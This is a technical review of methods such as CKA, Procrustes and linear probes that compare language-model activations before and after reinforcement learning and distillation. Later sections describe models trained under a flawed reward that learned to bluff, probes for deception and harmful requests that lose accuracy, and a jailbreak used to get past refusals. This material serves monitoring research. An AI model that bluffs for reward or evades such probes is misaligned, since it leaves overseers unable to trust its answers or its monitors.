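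Changing the penalty produces other indices. For example, penalising large predictions instead of large weights gives a version of canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which counts every direction equally, however little it varies. CCA gives 0.5 in the worked example and, unlike per-dimension correlation, would still give 0.5 after a rotation. However, it also gives full weight to directions that contain only noise.

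Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, measured this trade-off on BERT, an early language model. They deleted the principal components of its last layer one at a time, starting with the smallest, and recorded when each index showed a larger difference than it did between two BERT models trained from different random seeds. They also trained a probe to classify sentiment from the remaining components. With nothing deleted, the probe was 80% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing.

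| Index | Components deleted before detection | Probe accuracy by then |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 97% | 63% |
| Procrustes | about 85% | 70% |
| Weighted CCA | about 55% | 75% |

Weighted CCA looks best here, but it failed a different test. It gave a larger distance between the seventh layers of two BERT models with different seeds than between the seventh layer and any other layer of the same model. Procrustes was a reasonable compromise and also did consistently well in Ding and colleagues' larger set of tests.

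### When the score and the model's behaviour disagree

CKA can also fall sharply when nothing important has changed. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, studied what happens when one group of points moves away from the rest. If the smaller group, S, contains a fraction ρ of the points, then as the distance grows CKA between the original and altered points approaches

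ρ/(1 − ρ) × ‖average of S‖² / (average of ‖x‖²) × √d

where d is the effective number of dimensions that the original activations occupy. A single outlier among 10,000 points makes the first factor about 0.0001, so it can pull the score close to zero by itself.

One test of CKA used activations from an image classifier's last layer before the output, on 10,000 training images. The test moved the activations for one class away from the others without crossing the boundaries between classes. CKA fell towards 0, even though a single linear classifier could still sort both the original and the altered activations with over 90% accuracy.

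CKA can also be high for layers that differ substantially. Davari and colleagues compared a normally trained image network with one trained on random labels and an untrained one. The networks' early layers had fairly high CKA similarity, but their filters looked completely different, and probes showed that the layers were not equally useful.

Davari and colleagues retrained a network to match a chosen pattern of CKA scores between its layers while keeping its outputs the same. They could make all the layers look alike, or unlike, or make the chart of scores resemble a Christmas tree. Accuracy stayed between 85.3% and 85.7%, against 85.9% originally. Nobody trains reasoning models to manipulate CKA, so the experiment shows that scores can change this much with little change in accuracy, but not how often they do. They acknowledge that some of their transformations may not arise in many applications,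 but urge particular caution with public models whose training is poorly documented. Many checkpoint pairs include such models.

Both kinds of error concern what a model does with its activations. In *Does Representation Similarity Capture Function Similarity?*, Hayne, Jung and Carter (2024) disabled groups of units to test whether similarity indices capture this. For each group, they recorded the change in the network's performance and the change in what a linear decoder could read from the layer. Every index they tested tracked the change in decoding more closely than the change in performance. Procrustes and CKA did better on average than regularised forms of CCA, but their advantage was smaller for performance.

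Like probes, these indices can register information that the model never uses. *Model Alignment Search* (Grant, 2025) adds an intervention for this reason. The method learns a rotation for each network, swaps matching parts of their activations, and checks whether the receiving network then behaves as predicted.

### Large coordinates, few samples and pooling

The outlier problem is worse in language models because a few coordinates of the residual stream often take very large values, commonly at the first token of a text. Suppose one coordinate is 1,000 at the first of 1,000 tokens and 0 at the others, in both models. If the remaining activations have a typical length of 10, CKA is about 0.99 or higher even if those activations are unrelated between the two models. If training instead moved the large value to a different token and changed nothing else, CKA would fall almost to 0. Researchers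 can check for this by recomputing the score without the affected tokens or coordinates.

Using too few tokens inflates the score. For two models whose D coordinates are independent random noise, CKA is roughly

D / (D + N)

when it should be near 0. With 4,096 coordinates, the width of Llama-3.1-8B, 1,000 tokens give about 0.80 and 100,000 give about 0.04. Real activations vary mainly along far fewer directions, which reduces the bias. Much of it comes from the diagonals of the two dot-product tables, where each token is compared with itself. *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (2020) uses an estimator that sets these diagonals to zero.

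The other measures also have sampling problems. Kornblith and colleagues showed that CCA, or any other index invariant to all invertible linear maps, can't measure similarity meaningfully when there are more dimensions than data points. With fewer tokens than coordinates, the data also don't fully determine the Procrustes rotation. In *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, Ciernik, Linhardt and colleagues (2025) found that most versions of CKA gave stable results by 10,000 images, while one that emphasises close neighbours needed 30,000. *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* (2025) reports that CKA becomes misleading when it covers only a small sample of a layer's units, so dropping coordinates to save memory doesn't solve the problem.

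Some researchers pool activations by averaging them over all the tokens in a text, which gives one vector per text. This suits lasting properties such as topic, but it nearly erases brief events. A feature that rises by 10 at one token of a 500-token solution raises the average by only 0.02. The average is also the same wherever in the solution the rise occurs, so it can't show whether training made the model use a feature earlier or later.

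Chan and colleagues avoid this by comparing unpooled activations at every layer. But tokens from the same text resemble one another, so they aren't independent samples, and the hard mathematics problems in their main comparison yielded only 32 verified solutions.

### Controls for a sound comparison

A CKA of 0.97 is hard to interpret without knowing what score an unimportant difference would produce. Ding and colleagues used the distance between models trained from different random seeds as this baseline. For a reasoning model, the closest equivalent is to run the same reinforcement learning twice from one base model, with different seeds, and compare the results. If the two models differ from each other as much as each differs from the base, much of the measured change depends on the seed. Recomputing the score after resampling whole texts, rather than single tokens, shows the sampling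 error.

A comparison also needs a pair of models known to differ, to show that the index can drop on the chosen text. Chan and colleagues use Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and its distilled version. *System identification of neural systems* (2023) shows why this control matters. It used CKA to identify which of several networks matched a target. The correct network scored highest, but some wrong ones came close, even when the correct one had exactly the same weights as the target. Shuffling the tokens in one matrix gives another reference, the score when no row corresponds to its counterpart in the other matrix.

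The choice of text also matters because, as Ciernik and colleagues caution, similarity on one dataset doesn't necessarily carry over to others. For example, reinforcement learning on mathematics might reorganise how a model represents worked solutions without changing how it represents news articles. Chan and colleagues therefore use both mathematical reasoning and MMLU-Pro, a test covering many subjects. In both cases the two models read a fixed text, so the comparison excludes any differences that arise only when each model reads its own writing.

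Finally, Davari and colleagues recommend reporting more than one index. A second index is most useful if it detects differences that the first misses. Neighbour overlap adds local detail to CKA, but both ignore rotation, so per-dimension correlation is a better check of whether two checkpoints still share the same coordinates. To compare low-variance features, researchers can remove the largest principal components from both models and compute CKA on the rest. In the worked example, this removes a, leaving only b and b′, and CKA falls from 0.9999 to 0.

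## What similarity indices find after reinforcement learning

Three recent studies used CKA to compare models before and after reinforcement learning, and their results conflict. Two found that the score stayed high. In the third, it stayed high on mathematics problems but fell below 0.75 on requests to use a tool.

### Mid-training and reinforcement learning in PRISM

Runwal and colleagues compared three versions of each model: the original base model, the version after mid-training on about 27 billion tokens, and the version after RLVR. Their reinforcement learning pairs therefore compare the mid-trained version with the RLVR version.

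The CKA comparison covered Granite-3.3, Llama-3.1 and Nemotron-H, which each have about eight billion parameters. Nemotron-H replaces most of its attention layers with Mamba layers, which carry information along a text differently. Each model processed 200 texts from Wikipedia, 200 from C4, a collection of web pages, and 200 school-level word problems from GSM8K. The comparison used linear CKA at every layer, on activations averaged over all the tokens in each text.

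The table gives the lowest CKA at any layer between the mid-trained model and the reinforcement learning model. The last two columns give accuracy on 200 held-out competition problems from the MATH500 test.

| Model | CKA, Wikipedia | CKA, C4 | CKA, GSM8K | MATH500 before RL | MATH500 after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-3.3 | 0.9999 | 0.9999 | 0.9997 | 75.5% | 79.5% |
| Llama-3.1 | 0.9999 | 0.9999 | 0.9996 | 43.1% | 64.6% |
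| Nemotron-H | 0.9999 | 0.9998 | 0.9993 | 61.6% | 83.0% |

Mid-training lowered CKA far more than reinforcement learning did. On GSM8K, CKA between the base and mid-trained models fell to about 0.63 in Granite's last layer and about 0.41 in one of Nemotron-H's later layers. Llama's lowest score, about 0.71, came from web pages rather than mathematics. When Runwal and colleagues compared the base model with the reinforcement learning model, they got almost the same curves. So nearly all the change that CKA could detect had happened before reinforcement learning began. The drops also show that CKA could fall on these texts.

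The weights followed the same pattern. Runwal and colleagues measured how far training moved them, relative to their original size:

distance = ‖W(new) − W(old)‖ / ‖W(old)‖

For Granite-3.3, the change to the weights was about 0.175 in mid-training and 0.0003 in reinforcement learning, nearly 600 times less. After such a small change, a CKA close to 1 is not surprising.

But how far the weights move is a poor guide to what training achieves. When Runwal and colleagues applied reinforcement learning directly to the Granite base model, the weights moved by 0.0004, about as far as they had from the mid-trained checkpoint, but the resulting model scored about 37 points lower in mathematics. The paper describes the weight changes from the two starting points as identical, but it compares only their size and how they were spread across the network, so the two updates could have pointed in quite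 different directions.

The mid-training runs show how much the direction of a weight update can matter. Mid-training moved Granite's weights by 0.175 with science data and by 0.177 without it, but the cosine similarity between the two updates was only 0.52. After reinforcement learning on the same mix of problems, the model mid-trained with science data scored 52.9% on GPQA-Diamond, a test of expert-level science questions, and the other scored 35.5%.

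### Large gains with a flat score

Reinforcement learning raised average scores on six benchmarks by 8 to 12 points in Granite, Llama and Mistral models. These gains are slightly inflated because Runwal and colleagues reported the best checkpoint from each run. Even so, Llama's accuracy on MATH500 rose by more than 21 points while its CKA never fell below 0.9996.

During training, Granite's success rate also rose steadily on programming problems in its training set that the mid-trained model had failed in all 16 attempts. Runwal and colleagues take this as evidence that the model acquired new problem-solving strategies. That is possible, but a model with a 2% chance of solving a problem on each attempt would still fail all 16 about 72% of the time, so many of these problems may have been very hard for the mid-trained model rather than impossible.

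A large gain in accuracy may not need a large internal change, because a slight adjustment to the probabilities at each step of a solution could be enough. Suppose a solution has 20 steps and the model gets each one right 96% of the time. It will get the whole solution right 44% of the time. If training raises the rate per step to 98%, the overall rate rises to 67%, which is close to what happened to Llama.

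Some of the gain may also come from finishing answers properly, which a model could learn without learning any new mathematics. The mid-trained models sometimes fell into repetitive loops. During reinforcement learning, Runwal and colleagues penalised repetition and failure to stop, and they report that the trained model ended its answers correctly.

The choice of text also limits what the CKA scores can show. The mathematics texts were problem statements and did not include the 1,000 to 2,300 tokens that the models typically wrote when solving a problem. Two models could process a question almost identically and diverge only once they started to reason. Averaging over tokens would also hide differences that lasted only a few tokens. Runwal and colleagues resampled the texts and found that the scores barely changed, but resampling can't recover a signal that averaging has removed.

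They conclude that reinforcement learning works within the representational structure that mid-training established. Their evidence supports a narrower claim, that reinforcement learning preserved the main differences between the average activations of different texts.

### Embedding models and neighbouring tokens

Chan and colleagues avoided averaging by comparing the models token by token on text that contained long worked solutions. They were studying embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector for uses such as search, and wanted to know whether a reasoning model is a better starting point for one than the model it was trained from.

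Researchers took four pairs of models, each consisting of a model before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). They trained both models in each pair on the same 1.6 million examples to give related texts similar vectors, then tested them on three embedding benchmarks. The reasoning versions scored between 0.26 points lower and 0.67 points higher than their counterparts, a difference too small to matter in practice. The researchers also compared Qwen3-0.6B-Base with its post-trained version, which they class as a supervised fine-tuning (SFT) pair. The post-trained version scored 12 points lower on the multilingual benchmark but slightly higher on the other two.

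The paper calls the RLVR pairs "statistically identical", which is too strong because the largest difference was many times the variation between random seeds. The result is also only weak evidence that RLVR left the original models unchanged, since training on 1.6 million examples might have overwritten any changes RLVR had made.

Their direct comparisons are more informative. The main RLVR pair was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and Nemotron ProRL, which was trained from that distilled model in a long RLVR run. For contrast, they also compared Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with its distilled version. CKA stayed high across the RLVR pair but dropped across the distillation pair.

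Neighbour overlap showed a change that CKA did not. With ten neighbours per token, the average overlap was 0.068 for the distilled pair and 0.484 for the RLVR pair. A typical token kept one or two of its ten nearest neighbours in the distilled pair and six or seven in the RLVR pair. So the long RLVR run preserved the overall arrangement but changed about a third of each token's closest neighbours.

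Chan and colleagues suggest that RLVR may have grouped related reasoning steps together. Another possible explanation is that a token in a long solution has dozens of neighbours at nearly the same distance, so a tiny disturbance could reorder them without changing anything the model uses. Measuring neighbour overlap after random weight changes of the same size would help distinguish these explanations.

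They also call the change in neighbourhoods irreversible, because the overlap was still 0.474 after they turned both models into embedding models. To judge that claim, we would need to know the overlap between two embedding models that started from the same weights and differed only in their random seed. If that overlap were also about 0.5, the remaining difference would have little to do with RLVR.

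In the last comparison, Chan and colleagues trained a probe to sort news articles by topic from the earlier model's activations, then applied it unchanged to the later model. The probe transferred better across the RLVR pair than across the distilled pair. But topic is a broad property of a text, so a topic probe could easily keep working after training that reorganised how the model checks its own reasoning.

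### Whether the coordinates stayed in place

Chan and colleagues' least secure claim is that, for the long RLVR pair, the Procrustes rotation between the two models is nearly a permutation, meaning a one-to-one matching of coordinates. They convert the rotation's entropy into a score from 0 for an even mixture to 1 for a one-to-one match. The table gives the score on worked solutions and on MMLU-Pro.

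| Earlier model | Later model | Training | Worked solutions | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | SFT | 0.108 | 0.223 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Nemotron ProRL | Long RLVR | 0.161 | 0.834 |
| Qwen3-4B | Polaris-4B-Preview | RLVR on a model that already reasons | 0.437 | 0.971 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | SimpleRL-Zoo | Zero-RL | 0.948 | 0.996 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | SimpleRL-Zoo | Zero-RL | 0.992 | 0.998 |

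On worked solutions, the long RLVR pair scored 0.161. These models have 1,536 coordinates, and a random rotation of that many would score about 0.10. A score of 0.161 means each coordinate is spread over the equivalent of about 470 others, which is far from a permutation. A permutation describes the two zero-RL pairs well, and it describes the long RLVR pair moderately well on MMLU-Pro.

The same two models score 0.161 on one kind of text and 0.834 on another, which is odd because if training had simply rotated the coordinates, the same rotation should fit both. The models may really process long reasoning differently, in a way that a single rotation can't capture. Or the 32 worked solutions, all written by Qwen3-32B, may not vary enough to determine the rotation. If their activations vary mainly along a few hundred directions, noise will largely determine the fitted rotation along the remaining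 thousand or so, and the score will look random even if the coordinates have hardly moved. Fitting the rotation on half of the solutions and testing it on the other half would show which explanation is right.

The SimpleRL-Zoo pairs are the best evidence here on zero-RL, and they suggest that it leaves the coordinates in place. But Huan and colleagues found that another SimpleRL-Zoo model had changed very little from its base, so the models in these pairs may have been only lightly trained. Runwal and colleagues also applied reinforcement learning directly to base models, but for those runs they report weight distances and not CKA.

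### A drop on tool-use text

In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) found a much larger change while studying tool hallucination, in which a model invents a tool it doesn't have or uses one that can't do the job. They gave the model requests that need a particular tool, such as one for looking up the current time in a town, but provided either no tools or an irrelevant one.

One study trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which isn't a base model, on GSM8K using GRPO, the method DeepSeek used for R1-Zero. The training problems didn't involve tools, but the model hallucinated tools increasingly often as training went on.

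Yin and colleagues then compared the residual streams of the original and trained models. On problems like those in training, CKA stayed above 0.9 at every layer. On the tool requests, it fell below 0.75 in the early and middle layers. They interpret this as a sign that training preserved the representations for mathematics but, as a side effect, disrupted those for tool use.

A second experiment makes that interpretation harder to accept. It trained another copy of the same model on synthetic tool-use tasks and measured CKA on both tool tasks and GSM8K. CKA fell to about 0.86–0.88 in the first few layers on both kinds of text, but it should have stayed high on the tool tasks if reinforcement learning protects the kind of text it trains on. Compared with the original model, the hallucination rate also rose, from 34.8% to 90.2% with no tools available and from 54.7% to 100% with an irrelevant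 tool.

The drop in CKA also does not show what causes the hallucinations. Yin and colleagues trained linear classifiers to distinguish correct responses from hallucinated ones using the mathematics-trained model's activations. The classifiers did best on the residual stream from about layer 20 onward, with roughly 64% accuracy against 50% for guessing, whereas CKA had fallen most in earlier layers. An early change could still cause a later difference, but researchers would have to test that by restoring the original model's early activations and checking whether the hallucinations stopped.

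### What could explain the conflict

The studies differ in almost every respect that might affect the score.

| | Runwal and colleagues | Chan and colleagues, main RLVR pair | Yin and colleagues, GSM8K run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier model | Mid-trained models | Distilled reasoning model | Instruction-tuned model |
| Text compared | Wikipedia, web pages, GSM8K problems | Worked solutions, MMLU-Pro | GSM8K problems, tool requests |
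| Activations compared | Average over each text | Every token | Residual stream, pooling not specified |
| CKA after RL | 0.9993 or higher | High | Above 0.9 on GSM8K, below 0.75 on tool requests |

CKA on Wikipedia articles was 0.9999, even though they are very different from the mathematics, code and science problems that Runwal and colleagues used for reinforcement learning. So unfamiliarity alone doesn't explain the result for tool requests.

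The amount of training could explain part of the gap between the studies. Runwal and colleagues used a low learning rate and penalised drift from a reference model, and the weights changed by only about 0.03%. If Yin and colleagues' training changed the weights much more, their similarity scores should be lower throughout. But Yin and colleagues tested mathematics problems and tool requests on the same two models, so the amount of training can't explain why similarity fell so much more on one kind of text than on the other.

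The tool requests may also have been too similar to one another. CKA centres the data, so it depends only on how the texts differ. For a single feature, CKA is the squared correlation between the two models. Suppose training adds a random disturbance with a variance of 1. If the feature's variance across the texts is 100, CKA is 100/101, or 0.99. If the texts are so alike that the variance is only 2, the same disturbance gives a CKA of 2/3, or 0.67. Requests that all ask for a tool in similar words could therefore produce a low score even if training changed their representations no more than those of other texts.

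The choice of token could make this worse. Researchers often use the activation at the last token of a prompt, which in a chat model is usually part of a fixed template. In the early layers, that token's activation is almost the same for every prompt, because attention hasn't yet brought in much information from the rest of the text. Small changes would then have a large effect on CKA in the same layers where Yin and colleagues found the biggest drop. This is only a guess, since they don't say in their description of the method which tokens they used or how many texts they compared.

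Comparing the two checkpoints' activations separately for each text would help to test these explanations. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026), a study of models trained with GRPO, does this by taking the cosine similarity between their activations for the same example. This similarity doesn't depend on how varied the other examples are, so it would stay high if the low CKA came mainly from requests that were too alike. It would also show whether the activations had changed for all the requests or only for a few outliers.

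Finally, the starting model may affect the result. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had already been trained to respond to requests in a particular way, and further training on mathematics might have disturbed that behaviour more than it disturbed general knowledge. Repeating the GSM8K run starting from the base version, Qwen2.5-7B, would test this.

Together, these explanations still don't fully account for the model that Yin and colleagues trained on tool use. Its CKA fell to about 0.86–0.88 on ordinary GSM8K problems, while Runwal and colleagues never saw a score below 0.9993 on text from the same source. Different pooling or a larger update might be responsible, but neither study reports enough to tell. Runwal and colleagues have released their models, so other researchers could test them on the tool requests and test Yin and colleagues' models on Wikipedia, using the same code and tokens. If CKA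 fell on tool requests in both sets of models, the text would be the likely cause. If it fell only in Yin and colleagues' models, the cause would more likely be the starting model or the training.

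## Whether probes trained on the base model still work

A probe can show what happened to a particular property, while a similarity index gives one score for a whole layer. The researcher trains the probe on the base model, for example to separate harmful requests from harmless ones, and then applies it unchanged to the later model, as Chan and colleagues did with news topics. If the probe still works, the property can still be read along the same direction.

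The probe gives each activation x a score:

score = w · x + b

The weights w and the offset b come from the base model. To transfer the probe, the researcher keeps both fixed and takes x from the same layer of the later model. Scores above a cutoff, usually zero, count as "harmful".

The usual measure of success is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The AUC depends only on how the scores rank the prompts, so the choice of cutoff doesn't affect it.

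The researcher also trains a new probe on the later model to see how well any linear probe can do. If both probes work, the information is still readable in the same direction. If only the new one works, the information is still readable, but in a different direction. If neither works, training may have removed the information or put it in a form that no linear probe can read. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) also distinguishes between a concept that one probe no longer detects and a concept that is no longer in the layer. In most of its experiments, a refitted linear probe could still find the concept.

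### Harmful requests after distillation

The most thorough test of transferred probes on reasoning models studies distillation, not reinforcement learning. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes to detect harmful requests on four base models, then applied each probe unchanged to two models derived from that base, the DeepSeek-R1 distilled model and the developer's own instruction-tuned model.

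The training prompts came from XSTest, a set of 250 safe and 200 unsafe requests. By design, both classes contain the same alarming words. For example, asking how to kill a Python process is safe, while asking how to kill a person is not. Tsatsos averaged the residual stream over the last eight tokens of each prompt and fitted a logistic regression to the averages.

Tsatsos divided the prompts into eight groups, keeping safe and unsafe prompts with the same alarming words together, to stop the probe from succeeding by memorising words. Tsatsos trained each probe on seven groups, chose the layer using only those seven, and tested the probe on the eighth. The table gives the average AUCs over the eight tests and the angle by which each successor's safety direction had turned. The safety direction runs from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one.

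| Base model | Base probe on base | Base probe on distilled model | Distilled model's own probe | Rotation, distilled | Base probe on instruction-tuned model | Rotation, instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.875 | 0.881 | 34.9° | 0.872 | 33.6° |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 0.897 | 0.930 | 35.1° | 0.925 | 24.2° |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.903 | 0.923 | 31.2° | 0.926 | 17.4° |
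| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.942 | 0.958 | 30.5° | 0.938 | 17.1° |

On the distilled models, the AUC changed by −0.011 to +0.010. The true change could be somewhat larger. The margins of error include a loss of 0.045 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and they are too narrow because any two of the eight tests shared most of their training prompts.

Tsatsos repeated the test on OR-Bench, which contains 655 toxic requests and 1,319 harmless ones that sound harmful. The probes weren't trained on any OR-Bench prompts. Their AUC changed by between −0.015 and +0.042 from the base models to the distilled ones, so the result doesn't depend on XSTest alone.

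### Why rotation need not break a probe

A direction can turn by 35 degrees without affecting the probe because, in a space with thousands of dimensions, directions 35 degrees apart are still very similar. Two unrelated directions in such a space are almost always close to 90 degrees apart.

A simple model shows how much accuracy a rotation should cost. Suppose the activations of safe and unsafe prompts form two round clouds of the same size. Measured along any direction, each cloud has a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The centres are a distance D apart. The best linear probe reads along the line joining the centres, and the separation it achieves is

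d = D / σ

Now suppose the line turns by an angle θ while the probe stays as it was. Along the probe's direction, the centres are only D cos θ apart. The spread is still σ, because a round cloud is equally wide in every direction. So the transferred probe keeps a share cos θ of the separation:

d(transferred) = d × cos θ

To convert a separation into an AUC, take one prompt from each class and subtract their scores. In units of σ, the difference has an average of d and a standard deviation of √2. The chance that the unsafe prompt scores higher is therefore

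AUC = Φ(d / √2)

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable is below z. An AUC of 0.90 corresponds to a separation of 1.81. After a rotation of 30 degrees, the separation is 1.81 × 0.866, or 1.57, which gives an AUC of 0.87.

| Rotation | Share of separation kept | Separation | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 1.81 | 0.90 |
| 30° | 0.87 | 1.57 | 0.87 |
| 60° | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.74 |
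| 90° | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |

So even in this model, a rotation of 30 degrees lowers the AUC by only about 0.03. Tsatsos converted the AUCs into separations and compared each transferred probe with the distilled model's own probe. The transferred probes kept 98%, 88%, 92% and 95% of the separation (in the order of the first table), more than the 82% to 86% predicted from the angles.

Tsatsos proposes that part of the rotation happened in directions perpendicular to the probe's weights, where it can't affect the probe's score. This is possible because real activations don't form round clouds, so the best probe usually doesn't point exactly along the line joining the centres of the two classes. Suppose the safety direction has a component of 0.8 along the probe and 0.6 along a direction perpendicular to it. If training replaces the 0.6 with an equal component in a third direction, perpendicular to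 both, the safety direction turns by 50 degrees. But its component along the probe is still 0.8, so the average scores of the two classes stay as far apart as before.

The evidence for this explanation is weak. In three of the four families, the margin of error on the difference between the measured and predicted shares included zero. For the instruction-tuned models, the measured share was sometimes above the prediction and sometimes below.

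Tsatsos also checked whether distillation had turned the safety direction more than other directions, using 38 control directions unrelated to safety. Thirty-five came from splitting the eight prompt groups into two sets of four in every possible way. The other three separated prompts by whether they began with "How", contained a capitalised word after the first, or were longer than average. The safety direction turned slightly more than all 35 split directions in three model families and slightly less in the fourth, while the prompt-length direction turned more than the safety direction in every family. Distillation therefore seems to have shifted the models' activations generally rather than the safety direction in particular.

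### Words, cutoffs and false alarms

A probe for harmful requests could succeed just by detecting alarming words. To test for this, Tsatsos trained classifiers on the text of the prompts alone. The best one, which counted sequences of three to five characters, reached an AUC of 0.728 on XSTest. The base models' probes reached 0.878 to 0.931, so on those prompts they were clearly detecting more than the wording.

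The probes' advantage over the text classifier was smaller on OR-Bench, where the probes scored 0.669 to 0.840 and the classifier scored 0.640. For Llama-3.1-8B, the gap was within the margin of error. So a probe that transfers well may partly be detecting how harmful a prompt sounds, which we expect almost any language model to represent.

The false alarms support the same conclusion. With the cutoff at zero, the probes flagged 59% to 81% of OR-Bench's toxic prompts and at most 3% of a set of ordinary instructions, but they also flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts that sounded harmful.

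On the distilled models, the same probes flagged 38% to 68% of those harmless prompts, even though the AUC barely changed. Distillation apparently raised the scores of harmless and harmful prompts together, which preserves their ranking but pushes more of them over a fixed cutoff. An auditor who checked only the AUC would miss the large increase in false alarms.

Cutoffs also failed to carry over between datasets. Tsatsos tried a stricter cutoff that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest but only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench. Anyone who reuses a probe therefore needs some labelled prompts to reset the cutoff, though far fewer than they would need to train a new probe.

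### Probes after reinforcement learning

Tsatsos also tried models from SimpleRL-Zoo in a preliminary run. Their activations had a cosine similarity of at least 0.9998 with those of their base models, compared with 0.79 to 0.96 for the distilled models. The probes' AUC changed by at most 0.002, but probes would be expected to work on models that had changed so little. Tsatsos therefore drew no conclusion about reinforcement learning and left these models out of the main study.

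*Beyond Fixed Directions* found a far larger change in the direction that separates reasoning from memorisation. Such a change matters for DiRL, a training method that computes this kind of direction once before training and uses it throughout to guide exploration. The study compared Qwen3-0.6B with a public version trained with GRPO on school mathematics. It used 200 mathematics problems and 200 trivia questions of similar length, and took the activation at the last token of each prompt.

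The cosine between the directions before and after training averaged 0.453 over the 28 layers, an angle of about 63 degrees. It fell to 0.173, or 80 degrees, in the middle of the network. Yet a probe could separate the two kinds of prompt with an AUC of 1.00 in both models.

The study trained a new probe on each model and never applied the base model's probe to the trained model, so it doesn't show that a probe still works after reinforcement learning. The cos θ formula gives a rough estimate of how well the base model's probe would have worked, assuming round clouds. The trained model's own probe was 99.5% accurate, which corresponds to a separation of about 5.2. With that separation, a transferred probe would have an AUC of about 0.95 at the average angle and about 0.74 in the layer with the largest rotation. By these estimates, a probe can still detect a very easy distinction after a rotation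 that would make it fail on a harder one.

The distinction was also easy to make without looking inside the model, since a classifier that used only word counts reached an AUC of 0.991. The direction may therefore separate the vocabulary of mathematics from that of trivia, and we may learn little from it about how the model answers.

It isn't clear that GRPO caused the rotation either. The study calls its starting model a base, but doesn't establish whether this was the pretrained Qwen3-0.6B-Base or the released Qwen3-0.6B, which had already been post-trained. If the GRPO run started from the released model and the comparison used the pretrained one, the earlier post-training could account for much of the change. The study also had no control directions. Because it didn't rescale the activations, a few very large coordinates may have dominated the cosine. When Tsatsos skipped that step, the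 cosine for a single pair of models varied from 0.63 to 0.99 depending on which prompts were held out.

### A frozen probe on models that learned to bluff

In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) applied an old probe to models whose behaviour had changed completely after reinforcement learning. They gave a model logic puzzles, each with a list of facts and rules, and asked whether a certain goal followed from them. The model could answer yes and give a proof, or answer no and list everything that did follow.

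The reward scheme was deliberately flawed. The model got a guaranteed reward for claiming that the goal followed, even without a valid proof, but was rewarded for the opposite answer only if the list was correct. When the guaranteed reward was high enough, the model learned to bluff, claiming that the goal followed in nearly every puzzle.

The starting model was Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with some fine-tuning on these puzzles, so it wasn't a base model. Before reinforcement learning, Bottman and Oblomkov trained a probe to tell from the last token of the prompt whether the goal followed, and it was 99% accurate. They then applied it to ten models that had learned to bluff on the easier puzzles.

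| | Result on the ten bluffing models |
|---|---|
| Old probe, AUC | 0.92–0.99 |
| Old probe, accuracy with its original cutoff | 51–73% |
| New probe, accuracy | 97.5–98.8% |

The old probe still ranked the puzzles well, but its cutoff of zero no longer worked. Training had raised the scores of puzzles whose goal didn't follow, and most now scored above zero. They still scored well below the other puzzles, so a higher cutoff would have recovered much of the lost accuracy. The original cutoff still worked in the runs where the model stayed honest.

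This is much stronger evidence than the SimpleRL-Zoo result, because the behaviour that the probe concerned had changed. Word counts are also unlikely to explain the result, because Bottman and Oblomkov made each puzzle with an unreachable goal by changing one term in one rule of a solvable puzzle, so the two versions looked almost the same. But the runs lasted only 100 to 160 steps on a three-billion-parameter model, and most large reasoning models get far more training.

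Bottman and Oblomkov conclude that the bluffing models still represent the truth. But the model usually answered correctly when they trained the probe, so the probe could instead have learned to read the answer the model was about to give. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes this problem in probes for deception. When a model answers truthfully, the true answer is also the answer it is about to give, so we can't tell from the training data which of them the probe has learned. Once the model starts to deceive, a probe that reads the upcoming answer will score below chance as a detector of truth, even if the model still represents the truth elsewhere. The paper cites a probe that scored 0.261 after RLVR, where guessing would score 0.5.

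The old probe still performed far above chance on the bluffing models. Since those models gave the same answer to nearly every puzzle, the probe can't have been detecting only the final answer. It could still have been detecting the strength of the model's preference for that answer, which might be slightly weaker when the answer was false.

### Whether the later model uses the information

If a transferred probe works, the information is still readable, but the later model may no longer use it. Shrivastava and Holtzman (2025), in *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models*, tried to test both readability and use in instruction-tuned models. They studied questions that such models often refuse to answer, such as the average IQ of people in an occupation. Many of these questions have no reliable answer, but the study needed only the number the model would give.

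They ran the base model on a neutral sentence that mentioned an occupation, country, politician or invented name, and trained a probe to predict the number the base model gave for it. Then they applied the probe to the instruction-tuned model's activations on the same sentence. To check the probe's predictions, they used a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around refusals) to make the instruction-tuned model answer.

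For many attributes of countries and occupations, the base model's probe predicted these answers about as well as a probe trained on the instruction-tuned model. It did worse for politicians and invented names, where the instruction-tuned model's probes were often poor too. The correlations are probably somewhat too high, because Shrivastava and Holtzman reported the result from the best layer for each attribute.

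To find out whether the models used this information, they asked each instruction-tuned model to compare thousands of pairs, for example by saying which of two occupations has the higher average IQ, and turned the answers into a ranking. They compared this ranking with the predictions of probes, this time trained on the instruction-tuned models themselves. In the larger of the two Gemma models they studied, the correlation exceeded 0.7 for two attributes of occupations, average IQ and the share of women.

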